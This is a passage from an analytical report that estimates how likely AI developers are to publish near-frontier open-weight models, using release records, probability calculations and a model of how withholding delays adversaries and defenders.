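| Alibaba | Opened, August 2026 | Little change | Unclear |
| Amazon | Opened, December 2026 | Rising sharply | Small |

Rank moved in the expected direction in seven of the ten cases, though only partly for Alibaba in November. That week Alibaba's Qwen4-Max ranked ninth on Arena for building websites, the best result of any Chinese model, and 18th for agents, six places above Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was well ahead on the command-line test described earlier.

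Amazon doesn't fit the rank explanation, because it released the weights of its flagship model just as it caught up. Sales explain that decision better, since Amazon had little income from its own models to lose. Sales also fit the case of Meta, whose rank had barely changed.

The model-sales explanation fits six cases, and three are unclear. It clearly fails for Mistral, which returned to open weights while its business was growing. Alibaba's August release is the only case that fits neither explanation.

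Nine out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a case counts as a success if either explanation fits, and the table uses the same history that suggested the explanations. Country can't be the main reason for a switch within one company, and neither can founder control at Meta or xAI, where the same person was in charge throughout.

### From able to train to likely to publish

To release the weights of a strong model, a developer must be able to train one, expect to gain by publishing the weights, have permission to do so, and publish them while the model is still close to the frontier.

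| Step | Within twelve months of the frontier | Within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Able to train such a model | 16 | 6 |
| Likely to gain by publishing its next flagship | 10 | 2 |
| Permitted to publish today | 10 | 2 |
| Weights of a flagship at that level already public | At least 7 | 2 |

The first step excludes the most open developers. Models from Ai2, the Swiss consortium and MBZUAI's institute share the top score of 89 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*. None of those models has a current capability score, and MBZUAI's newest one is just outside the twelve-month group. Only 3 of the index's 18 points are for publishing the weights, so a high score mostly reflects open data, code and licences.

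The second step removes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Alibaba, each of which now sells access to its newest flagship without releasing the weights. This is the least certain of the four steps. In the earlier worked example, a developer stopped gaining from release at about $333 million in yearly model revenue, but most of these companies don't publish their model revenue. Zhipu may be close to leaving the group of likely releasers, depending on whether it releases the weights of GLM-5.4.

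No government is currently blocking any of the ten remaining developers, so the third step removes none of them. But seven are Chinese, and if China's final export rules stopped labs from publishing new weights, only Amazon, Mistral and Thinking Machines would be left.

At least seven of the ten developers have downloadable models within a year of the frontier: Moonshot, Amazon, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, Mistral and Thinking Machines. The newest models from Ant Group, MiniMax and StepFun score high enough to qualify, but it is unclear whether their weights are public. Only Moonshot and Amazon have downloadable models within six months of the frontier. By Raschka's measure, their models are about three months apart, so without Moonshot the best downloadable model would be about three months older.

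The steps leave out one way that a company that fails the second step can still release near-frontier weights, which is to publish a model it no longer needs to sell. Meta keeps its flagship closed, but its older model, Muse Spark Open, is also within about ten months of the frontier. Alibaba's August release is probably within that range too.

### The chance of at least one release

If developer i publishes with probability pᵢ, it holds back with probability 1 − pᵢ. When the decisions are independent, the chance that everyone holds back is all those numbers multiplied together, so the chance of at least one release is

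1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

The following probabilities are illustrative guesses. Each is the chance that a developer will, within the next year, publish the weights of a flagship model less than twelve months behind the best public model. They cover only the fifteen developers ranked in October, so Thinking Machines is left out.

| Group | Developers | Probability for each | Expected releasers |
|---|---|---|---|
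| Newest flagship closed | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Alibaba | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Shorter or mixed record | Amazon, Mistral, Xiaomi, Ant Group, StepFun | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Published flagships repeatedly | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The expected number of developers that release is 5. The chance that none does is 0.95⁶ × 0.7⁵ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.0002, so the chance of at least one release is 99.98%.

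If the four most willing developers all stopped releasing weights, the expected number of releasers would fall by almost two thirds, to 1.8, but the chance of at least one release would still be about 88%. Persuading only the best-known open labs to stop would therefore do little to prevent a release altogether. It would have a much larger effect on the choice of strong open models.

Under a stricter definition of "near", which counts only the six developers now within six months of the lead, the same probabilities give an expected 1.3 releasers and an 89% chance of at least one. If Moonshot then stopped releasing weights, the chance would fall to 43%. That figure is somewhat too low, because another lab could come within six months of the lead during the year. Still, the supply of the strongest open models clearly depends on fewer companies than the supply of slightly older ones.

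### When decisions move together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the developers' choices are independent. They wouldn't be if one law could apply to all of them. With a 10% chance of a law that stops all fifteen, the chance of at least one release falls from 99.98% to about 90%. Adding more willing developers couldn't raise it above 90%, because the law would stop them too.

A worldwide rule seems unlikely, so a national one is more realistic. If China stopped all eight of its labs on the list from releasing weights, seven developers would remain, with an expected 0.85 releasers and a 62% chance of at least one. A 10% chance of such a rule lowers the overall chance of at least one releaser only to about 96%.

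A funding shortage could also affect several labs at once. In mid-2026 Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight labs to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of the year, and expected their models to show the effect three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November, shows no sign of this effect yet.

#### Imitation

Developers also react to one another. When one developer releases a model's weights, a rival loses less by releasing its own, and DeepSeek's success in 2025 probably encouraged other labs to release the weights of their flagship models.

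Release dates that fall close together can make labs seem to imitate one another more than they do. The three best open-weight models of April 2026 all came out in the same week, too short a time for any of the labs to train a model in response. In February, MiniMax, Alibaba and Ant Group published models within five days of one another, the last on the day before Chinese New Year's Day, so the labs may have wanted to publish before the holiday. Imitation can more plausibly affect whether and when a lab publishes a finished model.

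#### The opening a closure leaves

When one developer stops releasing weights, another can win the users it leaves behind. Meta's closed launch in April left no strong American open-weight model from a large company. In October, Reflection released Beam the day after Muse Spark Open came out, and Marshall says Reflection pitched Beam against the Chinese models that many American companies were adopting. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, quotes Reflection's chief executive as arguing that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open".

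Two weeks later Mistral Large 4 narrowly beat Muse Spark Open on the Artificial Analysis index. In early November Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) noted that the model would become the best open-weight model from outside China if Thinking Machines released its weights. By 1 December Amazon had published Ergo, which beat Inkling 2 Small on most of the tests Amazon reported, so the lead among open-weight models from outside China had changed hands three times in under seven weeks.

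Meta's closure left these projects with a weaker competitor, but it didn't start them. Reflection and Thinking Machines already existed, and Amazon formed the Ergo team around January, three months before Meta launched Muse Spark. An opening can also attract only a limited number of developers. Interconnects counts only four substantial sellers of closed models and describes the open market as far more crowded, with use concentrated on a few models. A tenth strong open model may get hardly any users.

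Interconnects argues that if the United States banned large open models, another government could train and publish one, because training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with serving it to the public. This is plausible over several years but less so within the next twelve months, because no state institute now has a model that close to the frontier.

Imitation and replacement have opposite effects on the chance of at least one release. If two developers each have a 0.3 chance of publishing, the expected number who publish is 0.6, with or without either effect.

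| How the two decisions relate | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| Each always does what the other does | 30% |
| Independent | 51% |
| Never both | 60% |

The real relationship probably includes some of each. It is reasonable to start by treating the developers' reactions to one another as independent, but the calculation should include a separate term for a shared rule or funding crisis.

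### How long one developer's refusal delays anyone

If other developers are likely to publish, withholding a model mostly delays its spread. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models who has to wait, comparing *sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, with *distributed defenders*, the many people and organisations that maintain and protect software. A third group, *opportunistic attackers*, depends mainly on easy public access.

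When a developer withholds its model, adversaries and defenders each eventually get a substitute by another route, such as theft, distillation or another developer's release. The wait is random, with a constant rate λ of success per year, so the average wait is 1/λ. The rates of independent routes add up. Commey's starting values for λ are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These values are assumptions chosen to illustrate the model.

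With those values, withholding gives adversaries an advantage because they find a substitute sooner than defenders do. Commey measures this advantage as the extra time adversaries have the capability, discounting later time. Over an unlimited period, a group's total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), where ρ is the yearly discount rate, set at 0.35. The adversaries' total exceeds the defenders' by 0.18 years, or about 67 days.

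If other developers' releases add a route with a rate of 4 a year, the average wait for that route is three months, which is close to the recent lag of the best open models. Anyone can use it, so both rates rise by 4 and the adversaries' advantage shrinks to about three days. The original developer's choice also matters less. If it doesn't release, the chance that defenders still have no substitute after a year falls from about 50% to 1%, and the chance for adversaries falls from 39% to 1%.

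The calculation assumes the substitute is good enough for the task. A model three months behind in general ability may be further behind in hacking. It may also be hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so small organisations may not have a usable substitute until long after the release date.

Even if adversaries find substitutes faster, a developer shouldn't necessarily publish, because a release also helps opportunistic attackers and can't be undone. Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, counting benefits to users as well as harm.

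| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then public release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares aren't probabilities that a policy is right, and they depend heavily on the ranges assumed. The share for controlled access alone varies from 7.7% with narrow ranges to 32.3% with wide ones.

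Giving defenders a head start helps only if they deploy protection before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. At Commey's starting values, defenders need almost five months on average to deploy it. A two-week delay like the one Zhipu used for GLM-5.3 would succeed about 9% of the time, and the best delay in the model, 1.72 years, would succeed about 72% of the time. No open developer has delayed a flagship release nearly that long. Of the five releases Commey timed, three included the weights on the first day, and the longest delay was 264 days, for GPT-2.

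Nothing makes a company choose the policy that is best for society. Commey notes that a developer may withhold too much when it profits from exclusive access, and publish too much when a release hurts a competitor and other people bear the harm. The model also shares a weakness with the simple formula for the chance of at least one release, because it assumes that no single event affects every route at once.

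### Can a record this unstable predict anything?

Alibaba changed course twice in 2026, so a company's record from last year may be a poor guide to what it will do next year.

Of the fifteen developers ranked in October, three (Meta, Alibaba and Amazon) clearly changed how they treated their flagships during the past twelve months. The other twelve (80%) did not, so a release probability of 0.8 for the most consistent open labs is about right. By the same standard, 0.05 may be too low for the six closed labs. If each of them is given 0.2 instead, the chance of at least one release from a lab other than the four most willing rises from 88% to 96%.

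The usual reply to the critics is that reversals follow rank and revenue, so a forecaster can adjust for them. The switches give this some support, but the adjustment is harder to make in advance than it looks in hindsight. A single launch can change a company's rank, and outsiders often learn about its sales plans from the closed release itself. In April 2026, a forecaster who looked only at Meta's rank would have wrongly expected Muse Spark to be open.

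Forecasts about open-weight developers as a group are safer than forecasts about one company, because so far another developer has replaced each one that withdrew. In Raschka's comparison, which starts in 2024, the notable open flagships all came out less than six months behind the closed frontier. Four developers made them, and the first, Meta, has since stopped publishing its flagships. According to research that Björkegren cites, the number of developers making open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number making closed ones.

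Moonshot offers the clearest test of whether a developer's rank explains its decision to release weights. It has released the weights of every flagship since July 2025, and it is now closer to the lead than any other developer with an open flagship. The rank explanation predicts that once Moonshot catches up with Anthropic, it will keep its next model closed, as the American leaders did with theirs. If it releases the weights anyway, the explanation will have failed for a Chinese lab at the frontier, a case the record doesn't yet include.
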